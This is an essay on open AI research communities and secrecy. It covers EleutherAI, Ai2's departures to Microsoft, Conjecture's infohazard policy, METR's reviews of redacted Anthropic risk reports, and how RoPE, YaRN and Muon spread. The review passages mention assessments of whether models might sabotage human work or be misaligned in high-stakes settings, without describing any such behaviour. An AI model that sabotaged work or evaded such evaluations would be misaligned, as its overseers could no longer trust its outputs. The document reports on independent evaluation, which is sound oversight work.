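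The plan worked slowly. By the time EleutherAI wrote its history of the period, nearly a dozen people were working on interpretability papers, and their original channel had become so crowded that the group gave them a new section of the server. Pay was probably not the only reason for this growth. Members also no longer had to spend their time training large models, and several of the most active people, including Schoelkopf and Belrose, were fairly new.

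The non-profit institute that EleutherAI set up in early 2023 made the paid posts more permanent. Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit ran it, according to EleutherAI, and Leahy sat on its board while running Conjecture. Because Leahy and Black had given up their roles as organisers, setting up the institute also settled who was in charge.

Salaries meant that people could stop fitting research around another job, but EleutherAI still could not match what rival employers offered.

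### Ai2's researchers go to Microsoft

Ai2 has far more money than EleutherAI. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started it in 2014, and by 2026 it was producing some of the best-known fully open language models, the OLMo series. On 12 March 2026 it announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Later that month GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi and three colleagues: Sophie Lebrecht, who had been Ai2's chief operating officer; Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo; and Ranjay Krishna, who had led development of Molmo, a family of models that process images as well as text.

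By May the group had grown to at least ten people, with the addition of Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. GeekWire described the ten as including the core of the OLMo effort. They joined Mustafa Suleyman's Superintelligence team at Microsoft, which the company had formed the previous November. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that their work includes post-training.

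Microsoft wanted to rely less on OpenAI for its most advanced models, and had already recruited from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic before it hired researchers from Ai2. The Ai2 researchers had built complete models on much smaller budgets than those companies have. Because Ai2 publishes its data and code as well as its models, Microsoft could judge their work in unusual detail before hiring them. It could have used the published work without hiring anyone, so it presumably wanted their judgement about what to try next.

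The people involved have explained the departures differently. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, stressed cost. Farhadi wanted to do research at the extreme frontier, where companies spend billions, and Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of donated money. In his own statement, Farhadi focused on what he would do next, calling Microsoft a chance to build AI "from within a frontier ecosystem".

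People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that Ai2's funding was also changing. Allen's company and then his estate used to fund the institute, but most of its money now comes from the Fund for Science and Technology, a foundation with $3.1 billion that was set up as Allen had instructed. They said that all of Ai2's 2026 programmes were fully funded, but that the foundation was replacing its overall annual grant with funding for individual projects that Ai2 must propose. They expected the foundation to favour practical applications over building open models. A foundation spokesperson replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the foundation was still developing its strategies.

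The funding explanation relies on unnamed people, but it fits who left. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna all build models, and would have had the most to lose if the funder preferred applications. The foundation's reply doesn't contradict this explanation, since a mission can stay the same while the money for one part of it becomes less certain. Hilf's explanation is also compatible with it, because a foundation might well decide to fund something else if frontier research costs too much for a charity.

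Ai2 played down the losses. A spokesperson referred to "a small number of departures" and pointed to the new computing cluster provided through its grant from Nvidia and the National Science Foundation. Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, said that an experienced team remained to do the work. Hajishirzi had been one of the grant's principal researchers and had spoken for Ai2 at Nvidia's conference the week before the news of the hiring. Noah Smith, who leads the project, stayed. Still, ten people can include most of those who know how to build an institute's main product, even if they are a small share of its staff.

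Clark also disputed that a non-profit has to give up ambitious research. In an interview Ai2 published in May, he argued that Ai2's projects prove an institute can be open "and still operate at the frontier", and that a non-profit is free to do exploratory work that companies have little incentive to pay for. This is hard to reconcile with Hilf's remarks, unless Clark meant the frontier of research on particular questions rather than the most capable models.

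Events since then support parts of both views. The releases that Ai2 announced in November included work on model training, so the departures had not ended that programme. However, its newest large donation, the $5 million from Google, is for an application. Ai2 will add a simulated ocean to NeuralGCM, Google's weather model, and adapt it to project the climate 5 to 50 years ahead, Bishop reports. One grant from a company is little evidence of the foundation's plans, but it does suggest that applied work is easier to fund.

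Farhadi had moved between Ai2 and industry before. He co-founded Xnor.ai, an Ai2 spinoff that Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million. After leading machine learning work at Apple, he returned to run Ai2 in 2023. He, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their posts at the University of Washington when they joined Microsoft, so students there can still learn from them.

### Nathan Lambert and Trillium Labs

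Nathan Lambert, who led post-training for the OLMo models, also left Ai2 in 2026 but did not go to a large company. Much like EleutherAI's volunteers, he had begun his career with public work that employers noticed. He joined Hugging Face in May 2022, and after ChatGPT's release he wrote a blog post on RLHF that went viral. Hugging Face then had him build an RLHF team. In 2023 he met Luca Soldaini at a conference in Hawaii, learned that Ai2 was hiring, and joined the institute that October.

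In *Farewell Ai2*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert says it became clear after the release of Olmo 3 in late 2025 that changes were coming. He never got another big post-training project started. He wanted a fresh start and came very close to taking an industry job, and he doesn't blame others for taking one. In his view, researchers who would once have wanted to be professors now feel pressure to choose better-paid work, and those who want to take bold positions in the public interest struggle to find support.

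Lambert also admits he benefited from earlier departures. Senior scientists left for companies that publish little, creating what he calls a "power vacuum", and he and a few others of his generation rose quickly to fill it. He was almost unknown when he joined Ai2. This is the opposite of EleutherAI's cycle, since the departures created opportunities for the people who remained. The difference may be that Ai2 had salaries, computers and a continuing programme, so a newcomer had something to take over.

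Lambert disagrees with Clark about the frontier. He describes the Olmo models as obviously far behind it in performance, but thinks they are valuable because Ai2 publishes every step, which lets outside researchers ask detailed questions about training that its own staff would never have time to answer. On a visit to a leading university, he was delighted to hear many graduate students say they were building on Olmo. They can continue even though many of the people who made it now work at Microsoft.

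By November 2026 he was executive director of Trillium Labs. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, calls it his "new post-training non-profit". Its mission is to build "the open science of frontier AI", according to Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*. It appears to be at a very early stage, as its Hugging Face page lists one team member and no public models.

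Lambert has kept some commercial ties. Since June 2026 he has been a paid adviser to Arcee AI, which builds open-weight models, and Mercor, which supplies AI developers with data and evaluations from human experts. Interconnects explains that he took these roles to learn and sees both companies as allies in open research. He discloses the payments publicly, but they give him a financial interest in two companies that Trillium's work could well affect.

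Trillium's biggest difficulty will probably be compute. In a talk at Cornell University on 20 November, Lambert warned that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly moving out of reach for outsiders, much as pretraining had by early 2023. He showed estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute:

| Use | Early 2024 | Late 2026 (estimate) |
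|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | 5% | 55% |

Post-training has become so expensive partly because models now practise on long tasks. Lambert showed Microsoft AI data on a million practice attempts from one day of a training run. A typical attempt at following an instruction took two minutes, while the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Developers need many such attempts before they can tell which behaviour to reinforce.

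A researcher can understand this process and still be unable to carry it out at a non-profit. Microsoft's computers may therefore have mattered as much as its salaries to the people who left Ai2. Lambert believes the problem can be solved, but only with a lot of money and commitment.

### Counting the people who move

In September 2026, Frazier warned in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that AI companies are drawing professors and students away from universities, and that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. Researchers can measure such moves by tracking the employers listed on papers, or by asking new PhDs where they are going to work.

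Neither method would capture volunteers well. Many of EleutherAI's early members were software engineers or hobbyists with no academic post to leave. Some used only a username, and a web developer who spends evenings cleaning training data might never be named on a paper. If a volunteer moved from a technology company to an AI developer, the move would look like an ordinary job change, even if the volunteer work had made it possible.

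Counts of employers also record a move as a complete departure. They would show Gao as having left EleutherAI for OpenAI, although the discussions continued. The three professors at Microsoft could be classified as academics, industry researchers, or both. A better study of volunteers would compare their public code and messages before and after they were hired.

Knowing that EleutherAI volunteers later worked at AI companies does not show whether volunteering got them the job. EleutherAI attracted people who were already skilled and ambitious, and some of them would surely have ended up at AI companies anyway. To isolate the effect of volunteering, a researcher would need to compare volunteers with similar people who never joined. The researcher would also need to follow the volunteers who left without finding a job in AI, because EleutherAI's histories mostly name the members who did well.

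## What gets published: EleutherAI, Conjecture and the large companies

Researchers who move from a community to a company usually lose some of their freedom to publish. EleutherAI makes its findings public unless someone decides to withhold them. Conjecture, the company that Connor Leahy and Sid Black founded after running EleutherAI, kept each finding internal until several people agreed to release it. The largest AI developers publish some of their research and withhold the rest, usually without explaining individual decisions. People at all three kinds of organisation have argued that some secrecy makes AI safer. In a company, secrecy also protects profits, and outsiders struggle to tell the two motives apart.

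### EleutherAI's public channels

EleutherAI's members share ongoing research in text chat that anyone can search. Phang and colleagues say the chat's joking tone makes people more willing to post implementation details, half-supported guesses and failed experiments. Journals rarely publish failed experiments, so these conversations can save time for other researchers, including those at companies.

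The group would review a model or dataset before releasing it, but nobody reviews a chat message before it appears, and by the time someone objects, other people may have copied it. For messages, Phang and colleagues rely on community norms. They ask members to remember that their research could affect the world and might even contribute to catastrophic risks. That works only if the person typing recognises the danger, and a newcomer who finds a way to train models faster may see only the benefit.

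EleutherAI was public by default but did not publish everything. In April 2022, Leahy's new company, Conjecture, wrote in answer to readers' questions that EleutherAI had never had a policy of always releasing everything. Leahy later added that its members had delayed or never released several discoveries because they might have helped others build more capable systems. Leahy also said that the group would have refused to release a model larger or more capable than any before it, but that a copy of GPT-3 was acceptable because OpenAI had already built the original.

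Leahy did not describe the withheld discoveries, which would have defeated the purpose of withholding them. The claim is plausible, since members could easily have kept an idea to themselves or discussed it elsewhere, but outsiders cannot check how many discoveries there were or whether they mattered. Leahy also admitted that information is hard to contain in an open community.

### Why Conjecture took venture capital

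Leahy and Black founded Conjecture in London with Gabriel Alfour, who had run a company that developed software for the Tezos cryptocurrency. They introduced it in April 2022, after close to a year of preparation. Most of the early staff also came from EleutherAI. The founders wanted to do alignment research on a much larger scale than volunteers could manage. They said this required organisation, which was a major reason not to simply give EleutherAI more compute.

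Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022. Its investors included Nat Friedman, who also supported EleutherAI; Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Charitable funders were already paying for alignment research, so readers asked why the founders had chosen a for-profit company. Conjecture replied that those funders mostly made small and medium-sized grants, while it wanted an eight-figure sum for an unproven team. It had also found that grants came with more hurdles and conditions than venture capital. The founders kept control of the company and hoped to be able to spend a billion dollars within five years on many small research teams working in parallel. They called the choice practical, and would have changed their strategy if charities had offered them $200 million a year for alignment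 work.

Conjecture's investors would eventually expect products. The company planned to sell software built on its own language models, with separate teams for products and research. It argued that existing AI was good enough for an almost unlimited number of products, so it could make money without advancing capabilities.

One reader asked how Conjecture would prove to other AI companies that it was not racing them. Conjecture had no concrete proposal beyond saying so publicly and acting consistently "where observable". It had also decided to keep its work secret by default, which limited what other companies could observe.

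The founders believed that alignment research would almost inevitably turn up ways to make AI more capable. For example, a change meant to make a model more obedient might also make it far more efficient to train. Nobody can take back a published idea, so they wanted to think before publishing. Leahy compared the rule to wearing a seat belt. He expected to release most of the company's interpretability work.

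Leahy also wanted researchers to be able to ask for secrecy without harming their careers. As an example of what to avoid, Leahy described a reported dispute over Chinchilla, a 2022 paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The paper showed that developers could get better models from the same compute by training smaller ones on more text. Leahy had heard that DeepMind's safety researchers wanted to keep the result secret and that colleagues working on capabilities resisted.

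### Conjecture's infohazard policy

In July 2022 Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, hoping other organisations would adopt something similar. The policy covers information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It excludes information that would merely embarrass the company.

Some of the examples are obvious, such as code or a theory that makes networks train faster. Less obviously, employees are not allowed to reveal that Conjecture has used a training technique from someone else's published paper, or even that it is interested in one, because doing so would draw attention to the technique.

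The company also kept secrets from its own staff, because a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each of 30 people independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 succeed is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, it is only 74 per cent. If just five people know a secret and each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that it stays secret is 77 per cent.

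Conjecture's infohazard policy classes every project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. Members of named groups, which can include other alignment organisations, may know about a private one. Anyone may know about a public project. The policy classes EleutherAI's open Discord channels as public, so former EleutherAI members at Conjecture who still chatted there had to treat each message as a publication.

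An "infohazard coordinator" has access to every secret and private project. Leahy held this post, with Alfour, Black and then a colleague named Adam next in line. A finding goes through these steps:

1. When a project begins, its leader and the coordinator discuss what it covers, what people have already written down, who knows about it and who needs to. If it could conceivably lead to more capable AI, it starts as secret.
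2. They list everyone who knows in an access document. A member who wants to add someone must first talk to the project leader and give the other members a chance to object. The coordinator settles any dispute and can veto a choice that the whole team supports.
3. To make a secret project private, all its members and the coordinator must agree.
4. To make a private project public, all its members must agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve.

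The policy makes it much easier to keep a project secret than to release it. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and Leahy has to justify refusing. Release requires the agreement of everyone who knows the secret, so each additional person told can block publication. Readers pointed out this odd result soon after the policy appeared.

They also noticed that the policy sets out who decides but gives little guidance on how to judge whether an idea is dangerous. Conjecture intended to write better guidelines after a few months of practice. The outside reviewers were not in place either. The policy lists the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth only as people the company was considering.

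Employees who leaked secrets on purpose would lose their jobs. Leahy would judge whether a leak was intentional, or Alfour would if Leahy was the suspect. The company said it would treat honest mistakes leniently, at least in the first months.

On paper, Conjecture's policy separates safety from profit by covering only one kind of danger. But a faster way to train models is also a valuable trade secret, which an ordinary technology company would hide too. Conjecture's policy differs from ordinary commercial secrecy in that it lets employees share findings with other alignment organisations and gives outsiders a say over publication. Neither provision would make much sense if the only aim were to beat competitors. However, the outside review depended on reviewers who had not yet agreed to take part.

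### The 2023 critique

In 2023 two anonymous critics showed Conjecture a draft of a long assessment of the company, then published it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who fund or work on AI safety. They advised most job-seekers to prefer other safety organisations and urged donors to withhold money until Conjecture dealt with the concerns raised. Conjecture's leaders called the assessment a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line, but their general reply covers many of the points.

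| Criticism | Conjecture's reply |
|---|---|
| Its research fell below the standard of a workshop paper, with unclear assumptions and selective evidence. | It agreed that its output had been weak and said it had already written about this publicly. |
| It had withheld so much about its new research plan that nobody could judge it. | It said the critics had not engaged with its current direction, and suggested that they ask questions first. |
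| Leahy had helped to speed up the AI race through EleutherAI and Stability AI. | It blamed OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and said critics of the race should push for a ban on superintelligence. |
| Leahy had changed position on releasing models and could overturn the secrecy policy. | It said the critics had presented earlier releases as rash while calling the arguments for them plausible. It did not address the policy. |
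| The secrecy policy left only Leahy with a full view of the company's work. | No specific reply. |
| It had grown to at least 22 staff before finding a promising approach. | No specific reply. |
| It had no clear plan for balancing profit and safety. | No specific reply, although in 2022 it had argued that it could build products without advancing capabilities. |
| It had misrepresented itself to funders and officials. | It said it could not answer accounts of private conversations with the details obscured. |
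| It reacted defensively to criticism and rarely engaged with other researchers. | It offered to debate anyone, and said it had opened its strategy to unusually close examination by grant advisers in 2022. |
| Leahy had overstated the success of a 2019 attempt to copy GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. | It said the critics had used mistakes that Leahy had already admitted publicly as evidence of low integrity. |

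These criticisms don't all deserve the same weight. Conjecture accepted that its research had been weak, although one reader defended it for deliberately publishing quick, preliminary results while it searched for a better approach. The charge of misrepresentation is much harder to assess, because the critics relied on people they could not name and gave few details. They said that more than 90 per cent of the post came from public information and their own impressions of the company.

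Conjecture's critics argued that its secrecy was a problem even if nobody had behaved badly, because employees who cannot see most of the company's projects cannot tell whether it is making AI more dangerous, or warn its leaders if it is. They called the policy one of the most restrictive at any AI company, and suggested that Conjecture show its withheld plans to a small group of trusted researchers, who could tell everyone else whether the plans were sound. This resembles the outside review in Conjecture's policy, except that reviewers would judge the quality of research as well as the danger of publishing it.

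The critics also faulted EleutherAI for releasing its work too freely. They thought it should at least have staggered the release of GPT-NeoX-20B by giving vetted researchers access first. They reported that several safety researchers had privately warned Leahy that an open-source collective would be hard to control.

### From research to campaigning

Conjecture had changed direction by the time of the critique. Its early research was mostly on interpretability and included public work on sparse autoencoders, which separate the overlapping signals inside a model into parts that are easier to understand. In November 2022 it turned to cognitive emulation, an attempt to build AI systems that have limited abilities and reason in ways similar to people. Many of the interpretability researchers then left, including Lee Sharkey, who had led the work on sparse autoencoders. Larger laboratories later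 used the method widely.

Conjecture's first product was Verbalize, an automatic transcription service released in early 2023. The critics estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products, and they saw no sign yet of commercial success. Conjecture had failed to raise as much as it wanted from charitable funders, which made it more dependent on investors.

Conjecture's leaders meanwhile became better known for campaigning. Leahy gave many interviews and spoke to British policymakers. In its reply to the critics, Conjecture said that OpenAI should not have released GPT-4 and that developers without a solution to the alignment problem should stop. *The Compendium* (2024), which Leahy and Alfour wrote with others, argues at length that the race to build superintelligence threatens human survival. Andrea Miotti, another of its writers and a former head of policy at Conjecture,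 founded the campaign group ControlAI. The public could therefore learn much more about what Conjecture's founders wanted other companies to stop doing than about Conjecture's own experiments.

According to Conjecture, many organisations praised its infohazard policy but none publicly committed to a similar one.

### What the large companies stopped publishing

OpenAI published progressively less about its language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In 2019 it withheld the largest version of GPT-2 until November because of possible misuse. It never released GPT-3's weights, but its paper described the training settings in enough detail for EleutherAI to borrow them for GPT-NeoX-20B. The GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, so a volunteer group that wanted to copy GPT-4 would have had to work out the settings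 for itself. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for the omissions.

Google DeepMind had a stronger tradition of publishing papers, but it too became more careful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing interviews with current and former researchers, that the laboratory had begun to delay papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategic. The delay gives the company time to use an idea before its competitors can, and still lets the researchers get credit later.

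The overall decline in publishing is difficult to measure because nobody can count the papers that companies decide not to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, offers partial evidence. It scores major developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some of their questions and added companies between the two editions, so the real change may have been larger or smaller. The index also covers disclosures about particular models, not research papers. Still, it supports the impression that companies have become more secretive, especially about training data and compute.

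Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or "is commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". In October 2026 Anthropic therefore gave a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR would study what the public could not see and publish its conclusions.

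### The evidence Anthropic removed

The first major result appeared on 5 November. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR looked at test results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI.

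In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

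Lorica notes that the remaining public evidence puts the acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public figures. He may be right, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were uncertain about it.

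Comparing two versions of an earlier report shows why outside access is useful. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The version that METR read was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which readers of the public version alone would have had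 little reason to suspect.

### Secrecy for safety and secrecy for profit

Companies give three main reasons for withholding research: misuse, acceleration and competition. Misuse is sometimes easy to separate from the other two. For example, instructions for getting around a model's safeguards could help criminals but be of little value to a rival. Acceleration and competition are much harder to tell apart, because both are reasons to hide anything that would help another developer make progress. Anthropic's explanation for its redactions would fit either reason.

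Conjecture had the same problem on a smaller scale. In its 2022 question session, a reader asked whether its interpretability tools would work on more general systems. Conjecture said it expected them to, but that explaining why might be dangerous, and promised to put the explanation through its internal review. Another reader later asked what the review had decided and got no reply in the thread. Outsiders could not tell from this whether the idea was dangerous or unconvincing, or whether the company had no time to respond.

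Secrecy looks more like a safety measure if the company shares its findings with safety researchers elsewhere, allows unflattering conclusions to appear, or slows its own work on the methods it considers dangerous. A company that hides a training method but uses it to build its next model slows only its competitors. Anthropic let METR publish a finding that many people would consider alarming, which suggests it was not just protecting its reputation. But a company protecting only its technical lead could have done the same, since the conclusion is of little use to competitors without the methods.

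The most developed check is to let outsiders read material withheld from the public. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage human work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR concluded that the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. For its review of a later sabotage report, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

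Reviewers can confirm that a removed passage contains sensitive information and that the company has not misdescribed it, but not which of two good reasons led the company to remove it. That may be enough for most purposes. Someone deciding how worried to be about Anthropic's models needs to know whether the hidden evidence contradicts the public conclusion, and an evaluator who has read that evidence can answer without knowing the company's motives.

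Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback. Under the terms for the November assessment, METR could at least tell readers that something was missing, but Anthropic made far more redactions. The earlier reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal report, while the later team saw much more that the company wanted to protect, so the number of redactions is a poor guide to how independent a review is.

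Anthropic still decides which evaluators to invite. Its standards for them include expertise and independence, and it says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate. It is in early discussions with Hugging Face about such work. An agreement would let Hugging Face, which has close ties to the open research communities, see work that those communities cannot, though it would have to keep much of what it learned confidential.

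Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's stronger proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A subpoena would not require the company's consent, and legislators could read the evidence without publishing it. But they would need technical help to interpret it, and each additional reader would make a leak more likely, as Conjecture's calculation shows.

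## How methods and code pass into commercial models and back

The largest companies keep much of their research secret, but many AI developers still publish technical reports on their models. Some of the methods in those reports came from individuals and volunteer groups. For example, DeepSeek and the American startup Arcee AI both train models with Muon, a method that a researcher developed for a public contest in 2024. Volunteers also adapt companies' work, as one did with OpenAI's image generators in 2021.

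A company's own report or code is better evidence that it uses an open community's work than the lists of such companies that community members like to make. Even the report or code usually shows only that the company uses a method, not where its engineers learned it.

### Rotary position embeddings

Almost all large language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer computes several lists of numbers, or vectors. To calculate how much one token should influence another, it multiplies the "query" vector of one by the "key" vector of the other, number by number, and adds up the results to get an attention score. This score alone doesn't reflect word order, so the model also needs information about each token's position. GPT-3 learned a separate vector for every position.

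Early in 2021 Jianlin Su, writing in Chinese on a personal blog, proposed rotating the vectors instead. Su's method, rotary position embedding (RoPE), treats each pair of numbers in a vector as a point on a plane and turns it through an angle that grows with the token's position. At position m, the pair (x₁, x₂) becomes:

(x₁ cos mθ − x₂ sin mθ, x₁ sin mθ + x₂ cos mθ)

Each vector is turned by an angle θ per position. The attention score depends on the lengths of the query and key vectors and the angle between them. Turning a vector doesn't change its length. If the query is at position m and the key at position n, turning them both changes the angle between them by (m − n)θ. The score therefore depends on what the tokens are and how far apart they are, but not on where in the text they appear.

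Suppose that θ is 10 degrees and that both vectors start as (1, 0):

| Query position | Key position | Distance | Turned query | Turned key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | (0.643, 0.766) | (0.940, 0.342) | 0.866 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.866 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | (0, 1) | (0.866, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Moving both tokens four places along changes all the coordinates but leaves the score at 0.866. Doubling the distance lowers it to 0.5.

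In a real model, each vector has many pairs, which turn at different speeds. A vector of 128 numbers has 64 pairs, and pair d, counting from 0, turns by 10,000^(−2d/128) radians per token. The fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. The fast pairs help the model distinguish neighbouring words, and the slow ones help it track long distances.

Su's posts attracted interest among Chinese language researchers. Eight EleutherAI members then tested the method and explained it in English in *Rotary Embeddings*, which EleutherAI published on 20 April 2021, the same month as Su's own paper. Many members had first wanted to know how it differed from the original transformer's position method, which also used sines and cosines. The older method adds those values to each vector, while Su's multiplies by them.

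The members trained models that differed only in how they handled position, then measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better:

| Position method | Loss, about 125 million parameters, web text | Loss, about 1.4 billion parameters, The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Learned positions, as in GPT-3 | 2.809 | 2.240 |
| Learned distances, as in Google's T5 | 2.801 | 2.223 |
| Rotary | 2.759 | 2.173 |

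The larger rotary model learned about 30 per cent faster than one with learned positions and 10 to 20 per cent faster than one with T5's method. The extra calculations added only 1 to 3 per cent to the running time. Because EleutherAI had not invented the method, it had less reason than Su to exaggerate the results. It also published code for two common machine learning libraries, so other developers could try the method in an afternoon.

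EleutherAI used rotary embeddings in GPT-J. Black and colleagues kept them for GPT-NeoX-20B because the method had worked well for them in earlier models, and applied them to only part of each vector, as in GPT-J. Meta's 2023 paper on LLaMA credits Su with inventing the method and names GPT-Neo as the inspiration for using it, which is unusually direct evidence that a method passed from a volunteer group to a company.

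More recent reports confirm that companies use rotary position embedding but do not explain how they found it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rotating only the last 64 numbers of each query and key. The model's keys also supply the content that attention passes on, so the output would carry traces of absolute position. DeepSeek removes these traces by rotating each output backwards according to its own position. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (2026), by Chen, Yue and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, calls the method a core component of modern transformers for language, images and 3D. The paper presents a faster way to compute it on AI chips.

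### Position interpolation and YaRN

Rotary embeddings alone don't let a model handle texts longer than those it was trained on. At greater distances between tokens, the pairs of dimensions that rotate slowly reach angles that didn't occur in training, and the model's predictions get much worse. Developers could train it again on longer texts, but that is expensive.

In 2023, a developer known as kaiokendev and a separate research team both proposed position interpolation, a solution that requires less compute. If the old limit is L tokens and the new one is L′, the scale factor is s = L′/L, and the model treats position m as position m/s. For example, extending a limit of 8,192 tokens to 131,072 gives a scale factor of 16. The model treats the token at position 100,000 as if it were at position 6,250, which is within the original limit.

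The disadvantage is that neighbouring tokens are now only a sixteenth of a position apart, so the fastest pair turns less than 4 degrees from one token to the next, down from 57. EleutherAI reports that the model normally needs further training on 1 to 10 billion tokens to adjust, and even then gets slightly worse at short texts.

The next improvement came from a Reddit post, which proposed slowing the fast pairs less than the slow ones. This worked better than position interpolation on models with no further training, but worse on models with some. A GitHub pull request (a proposed change to shared code) then offered a fix. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues' *YaRN* (2023) combined the fix with a change to the attention scores.

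YaRN sorts the pairs by how many full turns they make within the old limit. Training covers every angle of a pair that makes more than 32 turns, so YaRN leaves it unchanged. A pair that makes less than one turn would reach unfamiliar angles, so YaRN slows it by the full scale factor. It slows pairs in between by a smaller amount. Its developers found that thresholds of 1 and 32 suited Meta's Llama models, but other models may need different ones.

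With 128-number vectors and the same extension from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, the speeds change as follows:

| Pair | Tokens per turn at first | Turns within 8,192 tokens | New speed, position interpolation | New speed, YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 6.3 | 1,304 | 6% | 100% |
| Middle | 628 | 13 | 6% | 43% |
| Slowest | 54,400 | 0.15 | 6% | 6% |

For the middle pair, 13 turns is about 39 per cent of the way from 1 to 32, so YaRN adds 39 per cent of the original speed to 61 per cent of the slowed one. YaRN also multiplies every attention score by (0.1 ln s + 1)², or about 1.6 when s is 16. This concentrates the model's attention on the highest-scoring tokens, which helps when there are many more tokens.

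JetBrains, which makes programming tools, used YaRN for this same extension, from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, in its Mellum 2 model. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the company applied it only to the layers that attend to the whole text. The other layers attend only to a short stretch of recent tokens, so long distances don't affect them. In JetBrains's tests, a model with no adjustment failed beyond about 32,000 tokens, and adjusting every layer the same way disrupted layers that had been working properly. JetBrains says that Google first reported this selective approach for Gemma 3, using position interpolation, and that Ai2 then adopted it for OLMo 3. OpenAI cites both Su's paper and the YaRN paper in the model card for its open-weight models, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

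Rescaling lets a model read longer texts but doesn't guarantee that it can reason about them. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) compares ways of using the method. In one test, a model averaged 24 with YaRN and no further training, 59 after training with YaRN, and 73 after training with a randomised version.

Some developers now avoid much of the problem. In Arcee's largest model, Trinity Large, every fourth layer attends to the whole text and uses no position information, while the three layers before it use rotary embeddings over a short window. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) observed in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that the model could handle texts longer than those it was trained on.

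### How Muon works

During training, a program calculates how changing each parameter would affect the model's error. An optimiser uses these results, called gradients, to calculate how much to change the parameters. For about a decade, most developers have used Adam or its variant AdamW. Researchers have proposed many replacements, a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses" according to Michael Crawshaw, a researcher quoted in the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026).

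Adam treats every parameter separately. But most of a transformer's parameters belong to matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers that work together. Muon updates a whole matrix at once:

1. It calculates the gradient for the matrix.
2. It adds this gradient to a running total of earlier ones, reducing the weight of the older ones each time. This total is the momentum.
3. It adjusts the momentum so that it has roughly equal strength in every direction.
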